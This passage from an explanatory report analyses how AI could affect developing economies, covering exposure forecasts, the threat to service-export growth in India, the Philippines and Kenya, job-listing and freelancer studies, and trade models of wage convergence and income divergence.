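The World Bank based these figures on current rates of AI adoption. It separately projected how exposure and adoption could change by 2035. Adoption in developing countries could increase more than tenfold, but the gap with high-income countries would still widen from 24 percentage points to 46, because rich countries started higher and are adopting AI faster. Exposure in developing countries would reach about 25% of jobs if AI improved at a moderate pace, and more than 50% if AI also spread to routine manual tasks in farming and manufacturing, where most of their people work.

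Poor countries could also benefit from AI that people use elsewhere. The World Trade Organization estimates, in simulations cited by the World Bank, that AI could raise global trade by 34–37% by 2040, partly by making translation, customs clearance and logistics cheaper. A coffee cooperative might find it easier to deal with foreign buyers, even if only one of its members used AI. However, more world trade wouldn't do much for countries with little to export, and the World Bank expects AI to reinforce what countries are already good at, with only small productivity gains for countries such as Ethiopia, where most people farm.

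### Building a knowledge sector from nothing

Forecasts like these start from the work people already do, so they can hardly capture Björkegren's most ambitious idea. If AI made an actuary's work 99% cheaper, Hulten's theorem would predict no gain for a country that has no actuaries, because it spends nothing on them now. But cheap actuarial work might let an insurer cover small farmers for the first time, and insured farmers might risk planting more profitable crops.

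The World Bank did test one scenario in which developing countries move towards the present job mix of rich countries over 40 years. Their exposure in 2035 would then be just over 30% instead of 25%. This still assumes that people move into office jobs, whereas in Björkegren's version a country might have a great deal of office work done with few people employed to do it.

Even a small sector of this kind would change the forecast. In the hypothetical poor country, AI added only 0.46% to output, while a new automated sector worth 5% of the economy would add more than ten times as much. Nobody has yet shown that a poor country can build such a sector, so leaving it out is a gap in the forecasts but not evidence that they are too low.

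GDP is also a poor measure of some of the benefits. A medical consultation that costs four cents adds almost nothing to GDP, even if it saves a life. The essay's author similarly accepts that where radiologists are scarce, AI could improve people's welfare a good deal without making the country much more prosperous.

The essay's more direct argument against the hope of an automated knowledge sector is that if AI can do the work without people, it can do it without *local* people, and the money goes to whoever owns the system. A London company that needs its accounts done would have no reason to hire a firm in Burundi that passed the work to an American model, because it could use the model itself.

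The argument that gains go to countries that already have knowledge workers is strong for knowledge work sold abroad, but weaker when people use AI within their own country. For example, a shopkeeper who pays $1 for AI stock planning worth $50 to her keeps $49 of the gain. The model's owner would get a larger share if it had few competitors and could charge her $30.

The IMF's estimate of a 2.2% gain for the poorest group leaves out AI profits that go abroad, because its model has no foreign ownership. That omission makes the estimate too high, but leaving out services that don't exist yet lowers it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

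## The case that AI closes the service-export route to growth

The IMF, the OECD and the World Bank forecast that poor countries will gain from AI, but less than rich ones. A more pessimistic view is that AI could leave some developing countries poorer than they would have been without it. These countries have grown, or hope to grow, by selling cheap labour to richer ones, and AI may soon be a cheaper substitute for that labour.

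### How cheap labour made countries richer

South Korea is the standard example. As AI Frontiers recounts, its output per person was $67 in 1953, and it had no natural resources to sell. It exported textiles in the 1960s, moved into heavy industry in the 1970s and electronics in the 1980s, and reached $33,000 per person by 2020. (Part of that rise is inflation.)

The essay calls this sequence a development ladder. A country gets onto it through labour arbitrage, which means doing work where wages are lower. If a garment worker earns $3 a day and an American would earn $150, the imported shirt is cheaper even when the poorer worker takes twice as long to make it and it has to be shipped across an ocean.

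Exports bring in foreign currency, which a poor country needs to import machines, fuel and medicines. They also let a factory grow far larger than local demand could support. Assembly workers learn precision and supervisors learn quality control on the job, and some of them later join local competitors or start their own firms. The early industries needed little capital, so the profits from one could help pay for the next.

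Manufacturing has become a harder route to growth. Over the past two decades, countries have run out of opportunities to industrialise while their incomes were much lower than South Korea's was at the same stage, a pattern economists call premature deindustrialisation. Services sold online looked like a good alternative, especially in African countries with many English speakers and decent mobile networks. These services don't need to be shipped, which matters to a landlocked country such as Rwanda. In 2013, Rwanda launched a plan to become the "Singapore of Africa" by building internet infrastructure that would attract foreign employers. Kenya has invested in call centres, content moderation and data labelling, and aims to create a million jobs in five years under its new outsourcing policy.

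India and the Philippines offer successful models of growth through service exports. *Automation without Borders* (Betai and Chen, 2026) puts India's share of the world market for outsourced computing and office work at about 36%, with more than four million employees. In the Philippines, 1.3 million outsourcing workers produce between 7% and 11% of GDP.

### Why a low wage may stop being an advantage

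Customers hire abroad to save money, and AI can shrink that saving even if people still do part of the work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American company has a million invoices to process each year. A clerk costs $1 per invoice in the United States and 15 cents in Kenya, so hiring in Kenya saves the company $850,000 a year. If AI processes the invoices for 2 cents each and clerks redo only the ones it fails on, hiring in Kenya saves 85 cents on each of those failed invoices and nothing on the rest.

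| Who does the work | Annual cost with American clerks | Annual cost with Kenyan clerks | Saving from hiring in Kenya |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clerks alone | $1,000,000 | $150,000 | $850,000 |
| AI, with clerks doing 10% | $120,000 | $35,000 | $85,000 |
| AI, with clerks doing 1% | $30,000 | $21,500 | $8,500 |

When clerks process only a tenth of the invoices, hiring them in Kenya is still clearly cheaper, but the Kenyan wage bill falls from $150,000 to $15,000. When they process only 1%, hiring in Kenya saves the company $8,500 a year, which may not cover the cost of managing a contract on another continent.

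The middle row also contains the optimistic case. The total cost of outsourcing has fallen by more than three quarters, so companies might send much more work abroad, including paperwork that previously went undone. Economists call this a productivity effect. But the volume of work would have to grow tenfold to keep every Kenyan clerk employed.

AI Frontiers predicts an outcome close to the bottom row. It warns of the "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that could take over a remote employee's job with little reorganisation. Some AI company leaders expect such systems by the end of the 2020s. The essay mentions an expected loss of perhaps half a million outsourcing jobs in India over three years, about an eighth of the total.

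Countries that lose service exports may not be able to fall back on manufacturing. Garment makers are starting to need AI-powered cutting and stock systems to compete internationally, and electronics firms rely increasingly on machines for assembly and inspection. A newcomer with low wages must then pay for the same machines as its competitors, so factories that would once have moved to a poorer country might stay where they are. Some experts think Bangladesh could lose as much as 60% of its garment jobs in 15 years, although, according to the essay, it is too early for concrete evidence of AI's effect on manufacturing.

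An export industry can also survive but teach fewer people. If a call centre earns the same foreign currency with a fifth of its staff, far fewer people learn how to run a business that serves demanding customers. The simple enquiries that new employees train on are also the easiest to automate.

### How the world can gain while a country loses

In standard trade theory, a country's gains from trade depend partly on its terms of trade, the price of what it sells compared with the price of what it buys. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) shows that technology can make the world richer but lower the price of a poor country's main export, labour, so much that the country ends up worse off.

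Their model has one formula for world output:

output = capital^α × labour^(1 − α)

"Capital" covers machines and also the skills of educated workers, while "labour" means unskilled work. The number α is the share of world income that goes to capital. Wages are what is left for labour, divided among the workers:

wage = (1 − α) × output ÷ labour

Automation raises α because capital takes over tasks that labour used to do. Wages rise with output but fall with labour's share of it, so the net effect on wages depends on which change is larger.

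For example, suppose the world has two units of capital per worker, half of the workers live in a poor country that owns no capital, and automation raises α from 0.4 to 0.5. In the next table, each starting value is set at 100.

| | Before automation | Just after | After capital has grown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| World output | 100 | 107 | 144 |
| Rich country's income | 100 | 115 | 154 |
| Poor country's income | 100 | 89 | 120 |

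At first, world output rises by 7% and the poor country's income falls by 11%. Any country with less than about 47% of the world's average capital per worker would lose. The rich country could compensate the poor one with less than a third of its own gain, but a government can tax winners to pay losers only within its own country.

Even in the short run, automation lowers wages only if capital is fairly scarce, which in this example means below about 6.2 units per worker. With ten units per worker, the same automation would raise wages by about 5%, because the increase in output would outweigh the fall in labour's share of it.

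In the last column, higher profits have led people to invest more until the return on capital is back where it started. Wages are now 20% higher than before automation, but the world needs about 80% more capital per worker to reach that level. If investment raised capital per worker by an extra 2% a year, this would take around 30 years, and a country could miss out on growth for all of that time.

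Korinek and Stiglitz also show that the recovery may never come if production needs a scarce input besides capital and labour, such as land or minerals, because the owners of that input can take the long-run gains and leave workers permanently worse off. Skilled workers can do the same to unskilled ones. But some inventions raise demand for labour, as microscopes and thermometers did by making human attention more useful.

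The model fits service exports imperfectly because it was built around unskilled labour, with textiles as the example, whereas present AI mostly reduces the need for office work. Call-centre staff in Manila are educated, so they would count partly as owners of "capital". More generally, a technology hurts those who sell whatever it replaces. By that logic, AI puts India and the Philippines at greater risk than Mozambique. Mozambique sells hardly any office work abroad and has to buy some, so cheaper accounting and software could even improve its terms of trade.

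The same reasoning applies to countries that export natural resources, because AI could help factories and vehicles use less fuel and metal. But so far, the AI boom has also increased demand for energy. The World Bank cites an International Energy Agency estimate that electricity demand from AI-related data centres rose by 17% in 2025.

### What job listings show

Economists can't observe what would have happened without AI, so most studies use a method called difference-in-differences. They compare two groups of jobs before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If listings for accountants fall by 15% and listings for machine operators rise by 5%, economists attribute the 20-point gap to AI. This works only if listings for both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

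The result most often quoted for developing countries comes from South Asia, where the World Bank (2025) found that job listings had fallen by around 20%, relative to other occupations, for the work AI was most able to do and most likely to do without a person. Software developers, call-centre agents, accountants and proofreaders account for much of the fall, according to the World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* Demand for call-centre agents dropped by 24% relative to demand for machine operators. Listings for lawyers, teachers, architects and research managers, whose work AI can assist but not easily take over, held up about as well as those for less exposed jobs.

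A 20% fall in job listings means a much smaller fall in employment. Suppose 200 people leave a firm of 1,000 each year and are normally all replaced. If the firm cuts hiring by 20%, to 160, it ends the year with 960 employees, a decline of 4%. First-time job seekers lose most, since existing staff can stay. The affected jobs are also a small part of the economy. About 7% of jobs in South Asia are highly exposed to automation by AI, according to World Bank figures in the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder.

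The timing also suggests that some of the fall in listings may have come from a technology slump that would have happened without AI. Listings fell immediately after ChatGPT appeared, when few firms could have reorganised their work around it. Interest rates were rising in late 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back.

Data on individual employers make AI a more convincing cause. The World Bank examined job listings up to March 2025 from 196,202 firms that had been hiring in South Asia before ChatGPT. Listings for highly exposed jobs (the 75th percentile of exposure) fell by 1.6% relative to those for less exposed jobs (the 25th percentile). This is far below 20% because it covers all kinds of jobs, including many that AI can assist but not replace. The fall was larger in the local branches of multinationals than in firms that served only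 local customers. Multinationals can easily move automated work between countries, and they have adopted AI faster. However, a slump in American technology spending would also have affected them more than local firms.

### Rich countries lost more listings

A much larger study points the other way. *Who Takes the Hit?*, by Jingyun Huang, Yan Liu, He Wang and Shu Yu, is a background paper for the World Bank. It covers 555 million online job listings from early 2021 to mid-2025 in 84 countries, half of them high-income, according to a summary from AMRO (2026), a research office that monitors East and South-East Asian economies. The study also uses difference-in-differences, comparing occupations that are more replaceable than the median with those that are less replaceable, and it accounts for some jobs reacting more strongly to interest rates.

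In high-income countries, listings for the more replaceable occupations fell by 5.8% relative to the others, and the gap grew over time. In middle- and low-income countries, the fall was much smaller and statistically insignificant.

If AI mainly moved work from people in poor countries to machines owned by rich ones, we would expect the opposite. Huang and her co-authors attribute the difference partly to slower adoption of AI outside rich countries. Employers that haven't adopted AI have no reason to stop hiring clerks because of it.

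That explanation works well for a bank in Lahore with Pakistani customers, but less well for exporters, because demand for their work depends on whether their foreign customers have adopted AI. In the World Bank's 2026 surveys, 24% of American firms used AI agents or automated processes, compared with an average of 10% in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. An American company that uses AI can stop sending work to an outsourcing firm even if that firm has never used it.

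The details of the 84-country study support this distinction. Among countries with similar incomes, AI reduced listings more where people had more schooling and better English and where the economy specialised in digital services. Those qualities made India and the Philippines successful exporters. An average over dozens of countries can be close to zero even if a few of them lose substantially, so the study doesn't contradict the South Asian results. The two also cover different sets of jobs, since those "more replaceable than the median" are a far broader group than the most replaceable ones.

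A study of online job listings in China from 2018 to 2024, cited by the World Bank, similarly found that AI had reduced demand for entry-level staff and for well-paid, highly educated workers, especially in the larger and richer cities.

These studies provide little evidence about the poorest countries. Online listings poorly reflect work in a country where most people farm and small employers hire through relatives. The World Bank itself warns that the data do not fully represent low- and middle-income countries. The listings also end in the first half of 2025, before AI agents could reliably do long office tasks.

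### Freelancers have felt it most directly

Online freelancing is probably the best place to look for lost exports, because contracts last days or weeks and a client can stop buying at once. Betai and Chen studied a leading platform where 91% of transactions cross a border. Most clients are in the United States, Australia and Britain, and many workers are in South Asia. Their data cover more than 2,700 skills from January 2022 to December 2024.

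To measure exposure, the researchers asked an OpenAI model how well AI could perform each skill with minimal human help, repeated the question 100 times and averaged the answers. On a scale of 0 to 10, copy typing scored 9.0 and soldering 2.9. They then compared how demand changed for more and less exposed skills after ChatGPT's release.

For workers in developing countries, the number of contracts fell by 34% at the average level of exposure, the number of active workers by 35%, and the value of the contracts probably by 43%. (The slides also give 53% for the value, but 43% fits the other results better.) There was no significant effect on freelancers in developed countries.

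These percentages somewhat overstate the damage because they compare an average skill with a hypothetical one that AI cannot do at all, and no skill on the platform scored zero. For two real skills, the same estimates imply that copy typing lost about 31% of its contracts relative to soldering. Some clients may also have moved their spending from exposed skills to others, which would widen the gap without reducing total exports as much.

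Freelancers who kept working had 37% fewer contracts, but each was worth 41% more on average, and the overall change in their income was statistically insignificant. Clients seem to have automated simple jobs and kept paying people for difficult ones. The share of work going to the top 1% of freelancers also rose by 17 to 20 percentage points, which favors an established developer in Dhaka over a student trying to get a first contract.

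Other research finds smaller or mixed effects. Researchers writing for Brookings, an American think tank, found that freelancers in occupations more exposed to AI received 2% fewer contracts and earned 5% less after new AI tools appeared in 2022. Experienced freelancers with higher prices lost the most, which is hard to reconcile with the growing share of the top 1% in Betai and Chen's data. The effect may be smaller partly because the Brookings study did not separate workers in developing countries from those elsewhere.

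AI's effect also depends on the kind of work. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2026) found that translators on an online platform lost work and income after ChatGPT's release, while web developers gained both. Yet Betai and Chen's scale ranks web development among the most exposed skills, so a high score doesn't reliably mean lost work. AI may have made websites so much cheaper that clients ordered more of them, whereas clients who can translate a document with AI for almost nothing have little reason to hire a translator.

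Some Filipino freelancers seem to have lost writing work to AI, as happened with translation. The Manila Times (2026) interviewed Ethel de Borja, who left a 15-year career in computing and wrote two 30,000-word books a month for 35,000 pesos each, or about $1,200 a month in total. By May 2025 she had no book projects left, and she blamed this on the popularity of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for long prose. The Philippines had roughly 1.7 million platform workers in 2021, but that total covers work arranged through mobile apps as well as websites and probably includes many drivers and couriers, whose jobs chatbots cannot do.

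AI has also created outsourced work, and some low-income countries sell services to the AI industry. People in Africa label images and sort text to train AI models, and remove violent posts for social networks. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, identified 17 major firms operating in 43 of the continent's 55 countries, serving mostly North American and European clients.

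These jobs are a weak first step toward development. In a survey of 81 workers, designed with a content moderators' union, Pidoux and colleagues found short contracts, pay below national averages and severe psychological strain. People who distrust their employer may have been more likely to take part, but the researchers found the same problems across companies and countries. All the union members on the research team have university degrees, so the work was hardly giving uneducated people a way into office jobs. The moderators' decisions also become training data for software that removes posts automatically. No one knows how many of these workers AI has already replaced.

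### Exports can grow while hiring slows

*Jobs, AI, and Trade* (Ohnsorge, 2026) shows that outsourcing firms in South Asia adopted AI quickly and slowed their hiring after ChatGPT's release, yet India's exports of computer services surged up to the second quarter of 2025. On this evidence, customers were still buying from India, and its firms were selling more while hiring fewer people.

That is a serious problem for the claim that AI will simply close the route. Exports still bring in foreign currency, and higher productivity may even help Indian firms win work from competitors elsewhere. But the role of exports in training large numbers of young people has weakened. Ohnsorge, the World Bank's chief economist for South Asia, finds that the risk is greatest for younger workers with upper-middling skills, such as new graduates in routine office jobs.

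India may also be an unusually strong exporter. It built its industry on a large supply of English-speaking graduates, and its biggest firms have long relationships with foreign clients. Those firms can sell the difficult work that remains after AI does the simple part, but a new call-centre company in Kigali starts with simple work and may have nothing else to sell.

Studies disagree on how AI affects offshoring. The World Bank cites one that found AI increased the services rich countries buy from developing ones, another that found no measurable effect, and Betai and Chen's study of freelancers, which found a large decline. Freelance contracts are short and often narrow, so AI should affect them sooner than a ten-year agreement to run a bank's computer systems. If the large contracts are renewed with far fewer staff, the change will appear in official trade figures later. IESE's *Will AI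 upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* (2026) treats the direction of the effect as dependent on how AI develops.

The longer-term trend looks better for developing countries. Between 2012 and 2023, the sectors most exposed to AI increased their share of employment in low- and middle-income countries, while the least exposed sectors lost share. But ChatGPT appeared only near the end of that period, so the trend mostly shows that people were moving into these sectors before generative AI arrived. The data also cover sectors, not occupations, and the ILO figures given earlier show that managers, professionals and technicians lost employment share in lower-middle-income countries over much the same decade. Both trends are possible if the growing sectors hired mainly clerks, sales staff and other junior workers.

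Employers are also optimistic. Few of the firms the World Bank surveyed in 2026 expected to cut jobs because of AI. But most firms serve local customers, and the manager of an outsourcing company can't know whether a foreign client is about to end a contract.

AI could open some new export markets. Good machine translation might let a Mozambican bookkeeper who speaks Portuguese serve customers in English. Betai and Chen found that AI improved the quality of work by freelancers with poor earlier ratings. Low- and middle-income countries also supply about a third of the world's exports of goods used for AI, such as electronics and chip components, but nearly all of this comes from middle-income countries, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand.

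Export industries can benefit from AI without selling anything digital. The World Bank expects that in Egypt, Ghana and Indonesia, AI will assist more export-linked jobs than it replaces, and that employment there is likely to rise as exports expand. But it also lists Egypt among the countries whose service exports AI could threaten.

### Why a small industry can matter so much

In Kenya, computing, finance and professional services provided only 2% of jobs between 2006 and 2019, but 19% of economic growth. Suppose a country grows by 5% a year and a sector like this supplies 19% of that growth. If the sector stopped growing and nothing replaced it, national growth would fall to about 4%. After ten years, the economy would be roughly 9% smaller than it would otherwise be.

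This example is a worst case, and it includes much more than exports. Kenyan banks and telephone companies mostly serve Kenyans, and AI could make them grow faster. Still, the example shows how a country could lose one of its main sources of growth with few job losses in its national statistics.

The people affected often have few alternatives. Youth unemployment exceeds 25–30% in parts of the Middle East and North Africa and is concentrated among the educated. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have all presented themselves as regional centres for service exports, partly because their private firms create too few formal jobs. A graduate in Amman who can't find outsourcing work may have spent years training for a job that no local employer offers.

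Over the next decade, 1.2 billion young people in developing countries will reach working age. World Bank economist Yan Liu concludes that these countries should adopt AI quickly, while it is still raising demand for skilled services, or they could find it harder to create good jobs. Adopting AI quickly may help an Indian firm keep its customers, but it won't help if those customers decide they no longer need an outside firm.

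The losses may also come before the gains. In the 46-country study by Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler discussed earlier, workers whose jobs AI could automate often already have internet access. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that workers AI could assist are more likely to lack it. For example, a call-centre agent in Karachi already has the connection that makes replacement possible, but a rural teacher who could use AI to plan lessons may wait years for one.

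### Money that migrants send home

Migration is another way to sell labour to rich countries, and for some places it matters far more than call centres. Tajikistan receives remittances equal to almost half of its GDP, and in 2021, 79% of the remittances that can be traced by country came from Russia. Murugan and colleagues found that counting remittances raised the AI exposure of 18 of the 19 countries where they exceed a tenth of GDP.

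Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador are less exposed than average to AI at home, but remittances are about a quarter of their GDP, and more than 80% of that money comes from the United States. If AI reduced remittances from the United States by 10%, the direct loss would be about 2% of GDP. By comparison, the IMF's low-productivity forecast for emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa is a total gain of 1.1% over ten years.

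Nobody has observed such a loss. Many of the migrants, like those from Tajikistan, do manual jobs that chatbots can't. If AI makes American households and companies richer, they may hire more builders and cleaners, and remittances could rise. The danger would be greater if displaced office workers started competing for manual jobs, or if robots improved enough to do them.

### Countries that would lose only a future option

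The service-export argument applies most directly to middle-income countries. India and the Philippines have the most to lose, while Kenya, Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have smaller industries that they hope will grow much larger. Most low-income countries export so few office services that AI can't destroy many existing jobs there, but they could lose the chance to build such an industry later.

Many low-income countries had little chance of growing through service exports. Few of their people have degrees, and a call centre also needs reliable electricity, good internet connections and staff who speak the customers' language. Rwanda was a plausible candidate because its government had prepared for this kind of work for years. Burundi would have needed much more progress before foreign companies considered it.

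Even successful service exports would not have employed most of a low-income country's population. India's outsourcing industry, the largest in the world, employs four million people, less than 1% of the country's workforce. Textile factories transformed South Korea because they could hire people straight from farms, but outsourcing firms mostly hire people who have finished school. A low-income country that never gets call centres loses foreign earnings and a place to train future managers, but it keeps factories as the main way of employing its farmers, unless automation closes those too.

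An AI Frontiers essay suggests that countries look for work that depends on physical presence or local knowledge, such as tourism, health care and education. Tourism brings in foreign money, and AI can't provide a safari remotely. Health care and education mostly serve people at home, so they would do little to pay for imported fuel and machines. The essay acknowledges that there is not yet a proven replacement for the development ladder.

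## The case that wages converge while incomes diverge

Korinek and Stiglitz expect poor countries to lose when machines replace unskilled labour, the main thing those countries have to sell. Present AI mostly replaces educated labour, which rich countries have far more of. *What Will AI Do To Global Inequality?* (2026), an essay in Oliver Kim's newsletter Global Developments, argues that AI could therefore bring wages in rich and poor countries closer together while their incomes move further apart, because some people would also earn money from owning AI.

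### When skill stops being scarce

The essay uses the Heckscher-Ohlin model, a theory of trade from about a century ago in which countries export goods that need a lot of whatever they have plenty of. Bangladesh, where most workers have little schooling, exports T-shirts, while Taiwan, which has many engineers, exports microchips.

Trade then evens out pay. If garment workers earn less in Bangladesh than in Turkey, buyers order more shirts from Bangladesh. Its factories compete for workers and pay them more, while Turkish factories have to pay less or close. In the model, this continues until the same kind of worker earns the same everywhere. A Bangladeshi engineer would then earn as much as a Taiwanese one, and Taiwan would be richer only because it has more engineers.

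The essay acknowledges that real wages are nowhere near equal. Assuming they are equal is useful because it isolates what happens to rich and poor countries when skill stops being scarce.

A small example shows the effect. Since pay is the same everywhere, we can treat the world as a single workforce:

world output = √((skilled workers + AI) × unskilled workers)

Economists call people without much formal education "unskilled", though sewing and farming take plenty of skill. One unit of AI does the work of one skilled worker, so the formula adds the two. It multiplies that sum by the number of unskilled workers because production needs both kinds of work, just as a clothing company needs designers and people who sew. The formula then takes the square root, so half of the output pays for skilled work and half for unskilled work.

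Suppose the rich North has 10 skilled and 10 unskilled people, and the poor South has 8 skilled and 72 unskilled. Without AI, world output is √(18 × 82) = 38.4. The 18 skilled workers split half of that and get 1.07 each. The 82 unskilled workers split the other half and get 0.23 each. The next table adds AI, with the North assumed to own 80% of it, as in the essay.

| | No AI | 18 units of AI | 64 units of AI |
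|---|---:|---:|---:|
| World output | 38.4 | 54.3 | 82.0 |
| Skilled pay | 1.07 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Unskilled pay | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Average Northern pay ÷ Southern pay | 2.05 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Northern income per head, with AI profits | 0.65 | 1.09 | 1.78 |
| Southern income per head, with AI profits | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| **Northern income ÷ Southern income** | **2.05** | **2.67** | **3.07** |

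With 64 units of AI, the wage gap disappears. Unskilled wages more than double, because each unskilled worker has much more skilled work to combine with. But income from AI is 64 × 0.5 = 32, or 39% of the world's income, and most of that goes to the North.

The South's average income still rises by 83%, and wages alone would have raised it by 57%. Only its eight skilled workers lose, because their pay falls by half. Skilled workers' pay also falls by half in the North, where some may own enough AI shares to make up for the loss, but few in the South will.

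In this example, average pay rises in any country where fewer than about 32% of workers are skilled. If we use the shares of office and knowledge work given earlier as a rough guide, average pay would rise by 81% in Mozambique and 42% in India, and fall by a third in the United States. Productivity forecasts rank these countries in the opposite order because they start from the work AI can do in each country. Mozambique gains here because the world's supply of skilled work grows greatly while the number of farmers and garment workers stays the same.

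However, Mozambicans benefit only if they sell something the world wants. A family that eats most of what it grows gains little when pay for unskilled labour rises elsewhere.

### How much of AI the South would have to own

The essay puts the South's actual share of AI capital in the low single digits. A 3% share would raise the income ratio in the example from 3.1 to 4.0.

To keep the old ratio, the South needs the 66% of world income it had before AI, or 54.2 out of 82. It has 80% of the people, so once pay is equal it receives 80% of all wages, or 40. The remaining 14.2 is 44% of AI income, so the South would have to own 44% of AI.

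The essay's version of the model gives a threshold of about two-thirds. No single figure is right, because the threshold depends on how much of the world's income goes to AI:

| AI's share of world income | Share of AI the South must own |
|---:|---:|
| 17% | 0% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 39% | 44% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 100% | 66% |

If AI accounts for little of total income, equal wages are enough to hold the income gap steady. If it accounts for nearly all income, wages hardly matter, and the gap holds steady only if the South owns as large a share of AI as it once had of all income. The South needs to own less if the gap was already wide.

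Economist Philip Trammell uses carrots to illustrate why AI's share of income matters for inequality. Two firms grow 60–80% of America's carrots, but this adds little to inequality because carrots account for a tiny part of the country's income.

### If machines replace the unskilled instead

*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020), by Alonso, Berg and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund, reached a bleaker result. It modelled "robots" that replace workers in general and, in one version, only unskilled workers. Rich countries have higher wages, so they save more by replacing people and install more robots. Investors then move money there to pay for the robots and the accompanying buildings and equipment, and output in poor countries falls for a time. When robots replace only unskilled workers, poor countries' exports also become cheaper, and those countries may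 stay poorer permanently.

The earlier example gives a similar result if the 64 units do unskilled work. Unskilled pay falls by a quarter, to 0.18, and skilled pay rises by a third, to 1.42. The North's average pay is now 2.7 times the South's, and its income is 3.8 times the South's. Income per head in the South rises only from 0.32 to 0.33, and it would fall without the South's share of the income from the robots.

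The robot model fits older technology better than the essay's model does. *Technology's Bifurcated Bite* (Berg, Papageorgiou and Vaziri, 2023) reports that in the United States, wage inequality began to worsen a few years after 1960 and workers' share of income fell, even though the economy created millions of jobs. Unlike that older technology, language models reached office work before most manual work. If cheap, reliable robots follow, the relative pay of a garment worker in Bangladesh could rise for some years and then fall.

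Unskilled workers could also lose out before robots can do their work. Lechuga López and Lara (2026) argue in *The Invisibility Hypothesis* that AI systems which decide on loans, insurance and contracts will favour people whose identity, sales and quality of work the systems can check. A farmer who sells for cash has no record of her sales, so she can't get credit or a contract. Without those she can't build up a record, and the next system rejects her too, while well-connected people in the same country remain part of the world economy. Nobody has shown this happening on a large scale, and AI could also help lenders judge people without formal records. But the essay's result depends on global demand for unskilled labour rising, and on buyers being able to find and pay the people who supply it.

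### The half of the gap that skills don't explain

Studies attribute roughly half of the income gap between countries to skills. If that means half in proportional terms, removing the effect of skills would shrink the fiftyfold gap between high- and low-income countries to about sevenfold, because seven times seven is about 50. The remaining gap comes from things such as roads, electricity, courts and management, which make the same person more productive in Denmark than in Malawi.

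AI might also assist educated workers instead of competing with them. If it doubled what each skilled worker can do, output and everyone's pay would rise by 41% in the square-root formula, and the wage ratio would stay at 2.05. The wage gap would widen only if skilled work could fairly easily replace unskilled work, as when engineers design a factory that needs fewer labourers. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) suggests that AI could either reverse or aggravate the inequality that earlier technology caused. AI makes predictions easier to make, but people must still judge what to do with them. If good judgement becomes more valuable, places with many experienced professionals gain most.

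The same trade model can even give the opposite result for wages. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) applies it to a small country that imports AI and sells its goods at world prices it can't influence. If the industry that uses AI depends heavily on educated workers, cheap AI makes that industry grow, which raises their pay and lowers unskilled workers' pay. The essay's result becomes more likely once the whole world uses AI, because the price of the industry's output then falls. An Indian software company could therefore raise salaries for a few years until its foreign competitors caught up.

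### Whether owners or users get the gain

The example treats everything AI earns as profit. But AI costs money to run, and if many companies sell it, competition should push its price towards that cost. The essay mentions this possibility in a footnote and accepts that the gains would then go to users.

This possibility can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a unit of AI costs 0.25 to run. When there are 64 units, each sells for 0.5, so competitors have good reason to enter the market. As they add more AI, its price falls and skilled workers move into work it can't do. The profit disappears at 400 units. By then all 100 people do work that AI can't, and output is √(400 × 100) = 200. Half of it covers AI's running costs, and everyone earns 1. Southern incomes have more than tripled, the gap with the North is gone, and skilled workers earn only 6% less than they did before AI.

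AI prices are falling fast, which suggests that the market is now closer to this competitive case than to a monopoly. That might change, because AI companies can't make losses forever and their running costs include chips, which few companies make. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) warns that a handful of model providers could become toll roads that much of the economy has to use.

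Athey and Scott Morton show how such a toll could leave a country poorer overall. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a clerk at an insurance company in Accra earns $3,000 a year, and a foreign provider offers AI that does the same work for $2,900. The company switches and saves $100. The clerk finds other work that adds $2,000 to the economy, but $2,900 now goes abroad, so Ghana is $900 worse off. If the AI cost $500, Ghana would be $1,500 better off.

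The company has no reason to consider the clerk's lower pay or where the money it spends on AI ends up. If the AI provider later raises its price, the clerk can be harmed again, because insurance costs more but the old job doesn't return. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm".

Capping the price of AI is hard because a provider can charge two kinds of fee. A fee for each use makes every service that relies on AI more expensive, and a fixed fee for access keeps small firms out. If a government limits one fee, the provider can raise the other, so Athey and Scott Morton suggest regulating both. They also suggest creating productive work for displaced people, for example in health care and education. Few low-income countries could dictate prices to an American company, though they could avoid contracts that make it hard to change supplier.

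The danger is greatest in middle-income countries with many clerks whom AI could replace. In Burundi, an AI service would more often do work that nobody had been paid to do, and people would buy it only if they thought it was worth the price.

### Less reason to study, and less reason to leave

So far, there are only hints that AI is lowering the skill premium, the extra pay that more educated workers earn. In a randomised experiment that Leigh describes, AI closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers, but a smaller productivity gap doesn't necessarily mean a smaller pay gap. American payroll data show some signs of slower hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI, while studies in Denmark and Australia find little evidence that AI is responsible. Milanovic (2026), in *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, writes that AI may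 complement some kinds of labour, but that its visible effect so far has mostly been to replace workers, such as programmers.

The premium could also fall without making anyone poorer. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) modelled AI that can assist with tasks, automate them or simplify them. In scenarios ranging from slow to rapid progress, AI narrows wage inequality and raises average wages. The main reason is simplification, which lets people with fewer skills do work they couldn't do before.

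In low-income countries, so few people have degrees and so few employers use AI that any effect on the wage premium for degrees is probably too small to detect. The finding that replaceable occupations lost job listings mainly in rich countries fits the prediction that wages will converge. But job listings don't measure wages, and the losses among South Asian exporters show that educated workers in poorer countries are also at risk.

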